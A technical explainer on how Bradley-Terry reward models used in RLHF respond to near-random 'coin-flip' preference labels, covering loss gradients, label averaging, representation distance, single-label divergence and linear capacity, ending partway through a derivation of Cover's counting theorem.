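# How Bradley-Terry reward models behave on coin-flip preference labels

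## What are a Bradley-Terry reward model and a coin-flip preference label?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can pick which of two answers they prefer. They usually train a reward model by collecting many such choices and fitting it to them under the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the difference between two responses' rewards determines the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other.

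When neither response in a pair is clearly better, or annotators split evenly, the recorded label might as well be a coin flip. The dataset doesn't distinguish these labels from informative ones. Random labels inflate the differences between rewards under some conditions, as people often claim, but shrink them under others.

### Collecting comparisons

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

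Teams collect the comparisons in different ways. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, which is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A labeler ranked four to nine responses to one prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that reply.

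Many interfaces also have labelers rate how much better the preferred response is. Lambert gives the examples of a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Most of this detail is lost before training. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest available strength and weighted the rest equally. OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark outputs of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties. Each remaining training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no record of how strong the preference was.

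Close calls are common because both responses often come from the same model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that comparison questions have no unambiguous right answer, "especially for pairs of similar outputs", and that such pairs played a large role in training.

### From scores to probabilities

An ordinary language model's final layer converts the last hidden state, a vector of internal activations, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The model takes the prompt and one response as one text, and the new layer computes the reward from the hidden state at the final token. The same network scores the other response in the pair separately, so neither reward depends on the competing response.

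The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link to human choices. In its original form every item has a positive strength s, and a judge prefers A to B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so r_A − r_B is the log odds that an annotator prefers A. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, so a reward of 5 is only meaningful relative to other rewards.

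For training, call the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected response the margin. The loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(margin) = log(1 + e^(−margin)),

and training lowers the average of this over the dataset. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this is logistic regression on reward differences. The table shows what some differences amount to.

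| Difference between the two rewards | Probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scored response | Loss if the annotator chose it | Loss if the annotator chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

When the reward difference is 4, the model predicts that 98 in 100 annotators would prefer the higher-scored response. If the label favors the other response, the loss is more than 200 times as large as if the label had matched the prediction.

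Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the training signal, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size, because training weighs reward differences against the penalty. Differences that are too large can therefore distort reinforcement learning even when the ranking is unaffected.

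### Where near-random labels come from

The preference probability p of a pair is the share of annotators, or of repeated judgments, that would prefer response A to response B. A coin-flip pair has p near 0.5, so a single recorded label on it carries almost no information. Labels are close to random for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the two responses are equally good, or flawed in different ways, and the annotator has to pick one regardless. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's data in which a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Both only ask a clarifying question. The annotator chose the one about running, but there is little reason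 to expect another annotator to do the same. The pair also shows the limits of filtering by stated preference strength, since Anthropic had already discarded the weakest preferences and the annotator presumably marked this one as stronger.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reproduces OpenAI's labeling instructions for its final evaluations, which cover pairs with different flaws. If two outputs were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the labeler had to ask which would do more harm to a user, and mark a tie if that was unclear. If the scale has no tie option, the labeler has to guess in those unclear cases.

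People's answers on close calls can be unstable over just a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent) where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) where they had called it "slightly better". With ten people and 29 pairs, the second figure is hard to distinguish from a coin toss, and the researchers tested their model only on the "much better" pairs.

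A label can also be close to random when every annotator is sure of their choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and attributed most of the disagreements to taste rather than error. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. A reader who likes thorough answers and a reader who likes short ones can both be quite sure of their choice, and both would probably choose the same way next week. But if the annotators are evenly divided between the two tastes, p is 0.5 and the recorded label depends on which annotator was given the pair. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model has one reward per response and no input for the annotator, so it cannot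 represent the two groups' different preferences. It can at best give both responses the same reward, which is also the right answer for the running pair.

Careless or hurried judging can also produce coin-flip labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had scored an identical exchange more than once. In one case, the chatbot had repeated the user's prompt word for word. The annotator scored this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, on a scale that runs to 100. The researchers take the 47 as a sign that the annotator did not read carefully. The annotator was scoring a single response, but the same lapse in a comparison produces a label unrelated to quality.

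Researchers can measure how much annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, so that annotators had to uncover the words with the mouse. The annotators disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. Skipping text doesn't necessarily show carelessness, since a reader can sometimes tell from the first line that a response is hopeless. The researchers make the same point about low word counts.

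Careless annotators will rarely turn a whole pair into a coin flip. If one annotator in ten picks at random and the rest read both responses and prefer A, p is still 0.95. Careless annotators mostly add scattered random labels to otherwise clear pairs, and about half of those labels will be wrong.

These cases are hard to tell apart in a finished dataset. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) discuss Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. They distinguish "apathetic" votes, from visitors with no incentive to take care, from "arbitrary" votes on responses that are difficult to rank, and conclude that the two are often indistinguishable. Asking the same person again helps somewhat, because someone with a settled taste will tend to repeat the choice, while someone who had no preference, or did not read,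 will often change it. But a repeated answer cannot show whether a different annotator would have agreed. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be consistent and still be answering a different question from a colleague who reads it as "emotionally supportive".

### Coin-flip pairs and wrong labels

A clear pair with the wrong label is a different problem. Wang and colleagues give an example with the prompt "How do you study for a test efficiently?" The chosen response is "That's a tough one," and the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice about breaking the material into parts, reviewing regularly and avoiding distractions. Nearly everyone would prefer the paragraph, so the preference probability of the chosen response is close to 0 and the label is a mistake.

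Ten more annotators would expose the mistaken label on the studying pair, but they would probably split on the running pair. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" corrects the studying label but makes the running label no better or worse. The pairs also differ in the margins that trained reward models give them, which averaged −5.86 on the studying pair and 0.0027 on the running pair across ten models. Applying σ to those averages gives probabilities of about 0.3 percent and 50 percent for the response that the annotator chose.

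Many discussions use "label noise" for both wrong labels on clear pairs and labels on coin-flip pairs. Grouping them is reasonable when estimating how many labels a second annotator would reverse, but misleading when deciding what the model should learn. The model should learn to favor the rejected response in a mislabeled clear pair, but to give each response in a coin-flip pair a one-half probability of being preferred.

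### Margin and gap

The margin is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. It is negative when the model disagrees with the annotator about which response is better. The gap is the absolute difference between the two rewards, so you can compute it without knowing which response the annotator chose.

On coin-flip pairs that were not in the training data, the two come apart completely. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by an amount d, and an annotator prefers A with probability p. The margin is then d with probability p and −d with probability 1 − p, so its average is

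p·d − (1 − p)·d = (2p − 1)·d.

At p = 0.5 the expected margin is zero, however large d is. Suppose a model has a gap of 3 on each of 1,000 unseen coin-flip pairs. About 500 of the margins will be +3 and about 500 will be −3, so the mean margin will be close to zero. The model predicts one side with a probability of 0.95 on every pair, but a researcher who looked only at the mean margin might think it was suitably undecided.

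This symmetry holds only for unseen pairs. Training on a label affects the two rewards, so the margin on that pair can be positive on average even though the label was random. Random labels can therefore inflate the mean margin on training pairs but not on unseen coin-flip pairs, though the size of the reward gaps on unseen pairs may still grow.

The terminology in the literature is confusing. Wang and colleagues use "preference strength" to mean the margin, which can be negative. Zhang and colleagues report the probability that the "chosen" response beats the "rejected" one, but by "chosen" they mean the response that the reward model scores higher. Their figure therefore can't fall below 0.5, and it measures the gap.

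The standard tests of a reward model use these two quantities. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen labelled pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the model scores the chosen response higher. A model is calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, when the gap is 2, annotators should prefer the higher-scored response about 88 percent of the time. On the 1,000 coin-flip pairs, a model with gaps of 3 and a model with gaps of 0.1 would both have an accuracy of about 50 percent. Only a calibration check would show that the first model is badly wrong, because it predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scored response about 95 percent of the time.

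## What does the training loss do with a pair whose label is random?

Training changes a reward model in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss on a few labelled pairs. One random label raises the chosen response's reward relative to the other, just as an informative label would. When the same pair gets many random labels, some favor each response, and on average the steps move the two rewards closer together.

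### The pull of one label

Write Δ for r_A − r_B. The margin is Δ if the annotator chose A and −Δ if the annotator chose B, so the derivative of the loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), with respect to Δ is

σ(Δ) − 1 after a choice of A, and σ(Δ) after a choice of B.

Training moves Δ in the direction opposite to the derivative's sign, so Δ rises under one label and falls under the other. Under both labels, the size of the derivative is 1 − σ(margin), which is the probability the model gave to the response the annotator didn't choose. It is 0.5 at Δ = 0 for either label, 0.018 at a margin of 4, and 0.982 at a margin of −4.

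This weight rises above 0.5 when the model scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one, and it keeps growing as that gap widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the weight as largest for pairs with similar scores and compares it to a search for hard examples. That description is right only for pairs that the model already ranks as labelled.

Coin-flip pairs contribute a growing share of the total gradient magnitude as training goes on. With 90 clear pairs at a margin of 4 and 10 coin-flip pairs with equal rewards, the clear pairs contribute 90 × 0.018 = 1.6 and the coin-flip pairs contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5, or about three quarters of the total. Much of the coin-flip pairs' contribution cancels when the gradients are added, because their labels are random.

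### The average over many labels

Suppose that many annotators label the same pair and a share p of them choose A. The average derivative is

p(σ(Δ) − 1) + (1 − p)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − p.

The gradient of the expected loss with respect to Δ is zero when σ(Δ) = p, or Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), the log odds (logit) of p. Because σ is strictly increasing, this is the only such value. Training lowers Δ when it is above this value and raises it when it is below.

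The average loss is lowest at a reward gap of Δ = 0 when a pair's labels split evenly, and at Δ = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 when they split 6 to 4. On an evenly split pair, a gap of 4 gives an average loss of 2.02, compared with 0.69 for equal rewards, so under these conditions random labels shrink the gap.

The relevant p is the share among the recorded labels, which can differ from the share among all annotators. Ten fair coin flips split 5 to 5 about a quarter of the time. They split 6 to 4 either way 41 percent of the time, and the loss is then lowest at a gap of 0.405 even though annotators as a whole are indifferent. With 100 labels, the typical gap is about 0.2. With a single label, the recorded share is 0 or 1, so the log odds are infinite and no finite gap brings the derivative to zero.

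Preference datasets often have just one label per pair, but averaging can also happen across pairs. For example, the two responses in each of a thousand pairs might differ only in a friendly opening line that annotators don't care about. If the model responds to friendly openings the same way everywhere, the thousand labels act like a thousand coin flips on one pair, and the reward for a friendly opening settles near zero. This averaging doesn't happen if the model can fit each pair separately.

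Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly show the effect of averaging over conflicting labels. If nearly everyone prefers A and a researcher swaps a share s of the labels, the reward gap that minimizes the loss falls from a large value to logit(1 − s). The gap is 2.20 with 10 percent swapped, 0.85 with 30 percent, and zero with 50 percent, so it shrinks well before the order of A and B changes.

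Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found this pattern in models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's data. The mean margin fell steadily as the share of swapped labels rose, halving at about 16 percent for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61 percent with up to 30 percent of labels swapped, and fell to chance only when half were swapped.

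The model trained on pure coin flips gave rewards that had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels, so its scores weren't random. Random labels contain no information about length, so the correlation presumably comes from the pretrained network or from chance imbalances in the labels. It doesn't show how large the differences in reward are.

Two other corruption experiments mean different things by "50 percent" noise. *PaTaRM* (2025) flipped half the labels, and a Bradley-Terry model fell to random performance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded preferences, replaced half the labels with arbitrary ones. In a two-way choice, half of those would be right by luck, so only about a quarter of all labels would be wrong. The model trained on them scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, compared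 with 0.843 without noise. When every label was arbitrary, the score fell to 0.532.

### Why the rewards never quite settle

At Δ = 0, each label on an evenly split pair pushes Δ up or down by the same amount, so the average push is zero. The labels pull Δ back towards zero on average only once it has moved away.

What follows is a back-of-envelope estimate of the resulting jitter, not a published result. Let η be the effective step size on Δ, so that one label moves Δ by η times the derivative, and let each step use a fresh fair coin flip. Near zero, σ(Δ) is approximately 1/2 + Δ/4, so each step gives

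new Δ = (1 − η/4)·Δ ± η/2.

Once the process has settled, the variance V of Δ must be the same before and after a step:

V = (1 − η/4)²·V + η²/4.

Solving this gives V = (η/2) / (1 − η/8), or about η/2 for small η. With η = 0.1, the variance is 0.05 and the typical gap is its square root, 0.22. With a gap of that size, the model predicts that 55.5 percent of annotators will prefer one response, when the true figure is 50 percent.

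At a gap of 0.22, a label that agrees with the model widens the gap by about 0.045, and a label that disagrees narrows it by about 0.055. The jitter persists because the difference between these two changes is small compared with either one, so a short run of similar labels easily outweighs it.

Research on chess ratings supports the estimate. In the Elo system, the winner of a game gains points in proportion to the probability the system had given to their losing, and the loser drops by the same number. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) points out that this is gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, one game at a time, with a fixed step size. It proves that the long-run variance of the ratings is at most proportional to the step size.

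*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) uses an approximation from earlier work in which each rating's variance is half the step size. A game moves both ratings, so their difference moves by twice the step. If the two ratings' errors are independent, the variance also doubles, so the variance of the difference is still half of its own step size, η. In simulations with 30 players, the formula predicted variances of 1,740 and 5,220 squared rating points for two step sizes, and Szczecinski measured about 1,762 and 5,807.

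The jitter is error in the scores at a single moment, and averaging or smaller steps can reduce it. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti show that averaging a player's rating over time brings it close to the true value if the step is small enough. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that the ratings concentrate on the true values as the step size goes to zero. Reward-model developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which has a similar effect, and they average the gradient over a batch of pairs. The 0.22 figure therefore illustrates how conflicting labels keep a gap open even when their average pull is zero, but it doesn't predict the gap in a finished reward model.

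All of this assumes that a new random label is drawn at every step. If training reuses one recorded label instead, every update pushes Δ in the same direction.

### Distance between the two responses

The step size η varies from pair to pair. Training changes Δ only indirectly, by updating the network's parameters, and the same update changes some pairs' rewards much more than others. The derivative with respect to Δ therefore describes only part of what happens in training.

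Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, work out how much. Let h be the hidden state at the final token and w the weights of the final linear layer, so that the reward is w·h plus a constant. The gradient with respect to w then has size

(1 − σ(margin)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The left-hand factor is the prediction error from the start of this section. The other is the representation distance, which is the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. If these representations are almost identical, any change to w shifts both rewards by nearly the same amount, so their difference barely changes.

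This formula is exact for the final layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound, which assumes that responses with similar representations are also affected similarly by parameter changes. They therefore measured the correlation between distance and the full sensitivity of the reward difference to the parameters. It was 0.93 for Gemma 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training and 0.93 after some training.

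Grouping pairs with nearly the same reward difference separated the effect of distance from that of prediction error. Within each group, the gradients grew systematically with distance, even though the model was about equally wrong on every pair.

RewardBench's reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients on average. In one example, the prompt is for a Go function that returns the largest prime factor of n. The two programs differ only in that the correct one tests whether j is prime and the wrong one tests whether n is. A programmer would clearly prefer the correct one, but the network places the two close together. A safety pair in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies lies much further apart, so it moves the parameters more for the same prediction error.

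To even this out, Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's own distance. A pair at a quarter of the average distance gets a weight of 4, and a pair at four times the average gets 0.25. NormBT uses a running average because the representations drift during training. Without the running average, Gemma's overall RewardBench score fell to 67.8, below the 72.3 it scored with the ordinary loss.

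The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent for two base models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs.

| Base model and training data | All categories, ordinary loss | All categories, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
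| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The overall gains are modest, between 1.2 and 1.7 points, and come mostly from reasoning. But for Llama trained on Skywork, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 86.0 to 83.8. In a check with five random seeds per method and 40,000 pairs, the reasoning gain averaged 5.2 points, with a reported error of 2.1, and safety didn't change measurably. The NormBT model also picked better responses in best-of-N sampling on 1,000 prompts, according to a larger reward model's scores.

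These experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which the size of the gradient directly sets the size of the update. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update, which would change the overall step. But they rescale after summing the gradients across the batch, so a distant pair should still outweigh a close one in the same batch.

A coin-flip label changes the reward model much more on some pairs than on others. If the two responses are near-duplicates, the update is small, so it hardly matters which one the annotator picked. But responses with different flaws can be very dissimilar, and then the random label causes a large update.

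In many disputed pairs, the two responses probably have distant representations. Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 disagreements from each of their datasets by cause and found frequent disputes over length, formatting and whether to refuse, which are all conspicuous differences. The long and short answers about the necklaces, for example, are unlikely to have similar representations. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the representation distance of the disputed pairs.

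If only the final layer learns, doubling the distance doubles both the change in w and the effect of a given change in w on the reward difference. The effective step η therefore grows with the square of the distance, and the typical gap in the jitter estimate, √(η/2), grows in proportion to the distance. By the same rough calculation, NormBT halves the typical gap for a coin-flip pair at four times the average distance and doubles it for one at a quarter of the average.

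So whether NormBT helps depends on which kind of close pairs the data contains. Xie and colleagues describe two kinds: near-duplicates, and pairs like the Go programs, where a small difference determines which response is better. NormBT strengthens the weak updates that the ordinary loss gives to both. Most close pairs in their data were probably informative, because they had removed pairs with identical ratings. They warn that datasets with a lot of noise or many near-duplicates may need careful handling. They didn't vary the share of random labels, so their experiments don't show how quickly the benefit would disappear as that share grows.

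An experiment by Wu suggests that pairs with small margins can contain a lot of information. Wu swapped the labels on 30 percent of the training pairs, either those with the highest margins or those with the lowest. Swapping the low-margin labels nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the high-margin ones left it largely intact. If the low-margin pairs had all been coin flips, swapping their labels would have replaced one set of random labels with another and done little harm.

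### What one reward can fit when some comparisons are noisier

p describes what annotators choose, and the loss fits it well. But an even split doesn't necessarily mean that the two responses are equally good, because annotators may have too little time or attention to notice a difference that matters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines this case.

In this model, each response has a deliberative reward, the score an annotator would give after taking in everything relevant. The log odds of choosing A over B are

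b + a·(R_A − R_B),

where R is the deliberative reward, a ≥ 0 is the attention that the comparison receives, and b is any built-in lean, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. If a and b are both zero, the label is a fair coin flip however large the difference in quality. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close".

Annotators might split evenly between a correct answer and a fluent one with a buried factual error. The Bradley-Terry loss would then pull the two rewards together, just as it does for the pair of clarifying questions about running. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only confirm the even split. When the annotators' attention, a, is low but above zero, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/a², so halving a quadruples the number.

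If attention is the same for every comparison and there is no lean, the ranking is preserved, and the fitted rewards are the deliberative ones multiplied by *a*. Varying attention causes a problem because the model gives each response a single reward, so the log odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Comparisons with different amounts of noise generally break this rule, and the fitted rewards can then only approximate their log odds.

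Xing constructs an example with deliberative rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Annotators favour the better response in every pair, but they see the difference between B and C much more clearly than the others. The observed log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. Adding the log odds for A over B and B over C gives 2.4 for A over C, far from the observed 0.4. With equally many labels on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

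| Comparison | Annotators who choose the better response | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The model ranks B above A, although A is the best response and wins both its comparisons. This happens because the best fit matches each response's total share of wins. A's two percentages add up to 120, while B's 40 against A and 88 against C add up to 128. B's lopsided win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, and collecting more labels in the same proportions won't change that.

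*AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking decision-making policies, gives another case where Bradley-Terry produces the wrong order even with unlimited data. One policy always earns about 0.85, and another earns 1 in 70 percent of runs and 0 in the rest. The erratic policy wins 70 percent of their comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it higher despite its lower average of 0.7. Most comparisons favor the worse policy here, whereas in the attention example every majority is right and the error comes from fitting them all with one set of scores.

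A reward model could have a second output for noise. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a mean and a variance. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that adding labels for whether individual responses meet a low and a high quality threshold is enough to determine both. Xing reaches a similar negative result for attention, where many combinations of reward, attention and lean give the same choice probabilities.

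Some evidence suggests that real votes deviate slightly from the adding-up rule. Xing tested 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairings of 32 language models. Inconsistencies around loops made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds, weighted by the number of votes, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Using one score per model made the fit worse by only about 0.0013 bits per vote, after allowing for noise.

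Pooling votes over many prompts and visitors can also create such loops, so the test doesn't show that inattention caused them. The test also concerns average scores for whole language models, and the noise in single comparisons may vary more. In a perceptual task that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and how strongly a given difference affected their choices varied sixfold from person to person.

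## When do random labels drive rewards apart instead of together?

Random labels drive rewards apart when each pair has a single label and the model can fit all the labels. No second label on the pair opposes the first, so every further training step widens the gap in favor of the response randomly labeled as preferred. How far the rewards separate depends on the number of pairs per trainable parameter and on how long training lasts.

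### One label per pair

A single label always gives a recorded share of 0 or 1, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a handful of labels can easily be unanimous even when the true preference probability is 0.8. If they are, the best-fitting gap is infinite, although the correct gap is 1.39. Three labels on such a pair agree 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent on a coin-flip pair, so repeated labels help to distinguish the two kinds of pair, which look identical in the data when each has only one label.

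Even in a large dataset, labels can drive rewards apart if some responses appear in only one comparison. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The thousand labels give a good estimate of the difference between the first two rewards. The single label favors the first response with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27, and either way the best-fitting difference between those two is infinite. The paper also proves that for any dataset size above 500 there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards have an expected loss on new labels that exceeds the minimum by an arbitrarily large amount.

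In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself, using a scaled log-probability ratio in place of a separate reward. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, every best fit makes the implicit reward differences infinite. They argue that these conditions are closer to practice than they look, because datasets typically have one or a few labels per pair while models have billions of parameters.

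When pairs share responses, the labels can still conflict. Suppose three responses get one coin-flip label for each of their three pairs. In two of the eight outcomes, the labels form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The three margins then add up to zero, so the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. In the other six outcomes, the labels form a ranking, and the best-fitting gaps are infinite. A single labeler's ranking, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, never contains a loop, so its best-fitting gaps are always infinite.

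### How fast the gap grows

An infinite best fit matters only if training gets far towards it. Suppose the annotator chose A, the two rewards start out equal, and the model can change Δ without affecting any other pair. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous (gradient flow), Δ grows at a rate equal to the probability the model gives to the other response:

dΔ/dt = 1 − σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ).

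Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from Δ = 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + t.

Here t is the step size multiplied by the number of times training visits the pair.

| t | Gap | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Once e^Δ dominates the left-hand side, Δ is close to log t, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the gap. With a step size of 0.1, t = 10 is 100 visits. If every visit used a new coin flip, the typical gap would settle at about 0.22, but reusing one flip for all 100 visits takes it to 2.2. A single visit moves Δ by only 0.05, so in one pass through the data, a pair's own label barely changes its gap unless the effective step is large.

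Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the same logarithmic growth occurs across a whole dataset. Their theorem covers linear models on separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights ranks every training pair as labelled. The weights then approach

w(t) ≈ ŵ·log t,

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. All the training margins grow without limit, and the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t. The direction of ŵ depends on the pairs that are hardest to fit. A pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−margin), so the pairs with the smallest margins eventually supply nearly all of it.

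Margins also grow without bound on clean, separable data, but random labels often make ŵ much longer. If no simple rule fits the labels, the model has to rely on small incidental differences between responses, and it needs large weights to turn those into a margin of 1.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the size of its final layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on validation images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The researchers attribute the rising loss mostly to the growing weights, since the classifications were improving. Improving accuracy is less reassuring for a reward model, because reinforcement learning depends on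 the size of the reward differences.

### Two similar pairs with opposite labels

When a model learns from two similar pairs with opposite labels, the two updates mostly cancel. The remaining update is concentrated on the differences between the pairs.

Take a linear reward with two features, so that Δ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the differences between A and B on each feature. The first feature might be a friendly opening line, and the second something incidental such as the use of exclamation marks. One pair has feature differences (1, a) and the annotator chose A. The other has (1, −a) and the annotator chose B. Starting from zero weights, each label has a gradient weight of one half, so the updates are proportional to

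½·(1, a) for the first pair and −½·(1, −a) = ½·(−1, a) for the second.

They add up to (0, a). The shared feature gets no weight, which is correct if annotators don't care about friendly openings. Both labels push the weight on the incidental feature, and by symmetry this continues throughout training.

Both margins equal a·w₂. If a = 0.1, margins of 2 require w₂ = 20. The model then gives a reward gap of 20 to an unseen pair whose responses have equally friendly openings but differ by 1 on the incidental feature. It predicts that all but about two in a billion annotators would make the same choice. If both labels had favored A, the model would have reached margins of 2 with weights of (2, 0) and given the unseen pair a gap of zero.

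The weight takes a long time to get that large. If training lowers the average loss on the two pairs, their shared margin m follows

m + e^m = 1 + a²t,

so it takes t ≈ 839 to reach a margin of 2 at a = 0.1, a hundred times as long as at a = 1. But the gap on the unseen pair is ten times the training margins from the very first step. At t = 10, the training margins are only 0.05 and the unseen gap is already 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the training margins would conclude that the model had barely begun to fit the labels.

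A little conflicting evidence on the incidental feature keeps its weight from growing without limit. Suppose the training data also contains two pairs with feature differences of (0, 1) and opposite labels. The data is no longer separable, and the loss is lowest at w₂ ≈ 0.2. The danger therefore comes mainly from features that vary little within the training pairs but a lot in the responses the reward model later scores.

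### How many random labels a linear layer can fit

Real models have thousands of features rather than two, and a theorem from the 1960s gives the number of random labels they can fit. If developers freeze the pretrained network and train only the final linear layer, each pair supplies a vector of d feature differences, h_A − h_B, where h is the hidden state at the final token. The layer's constant term cancels in the subtraction, so it doesn't help fit the labels.

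There are 2^n ways to label n pairs. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts how many of them some weight vector can fit. Provided that no d of the vectors are linearly dependent, the number is

C(n, d) = 2·[ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ].

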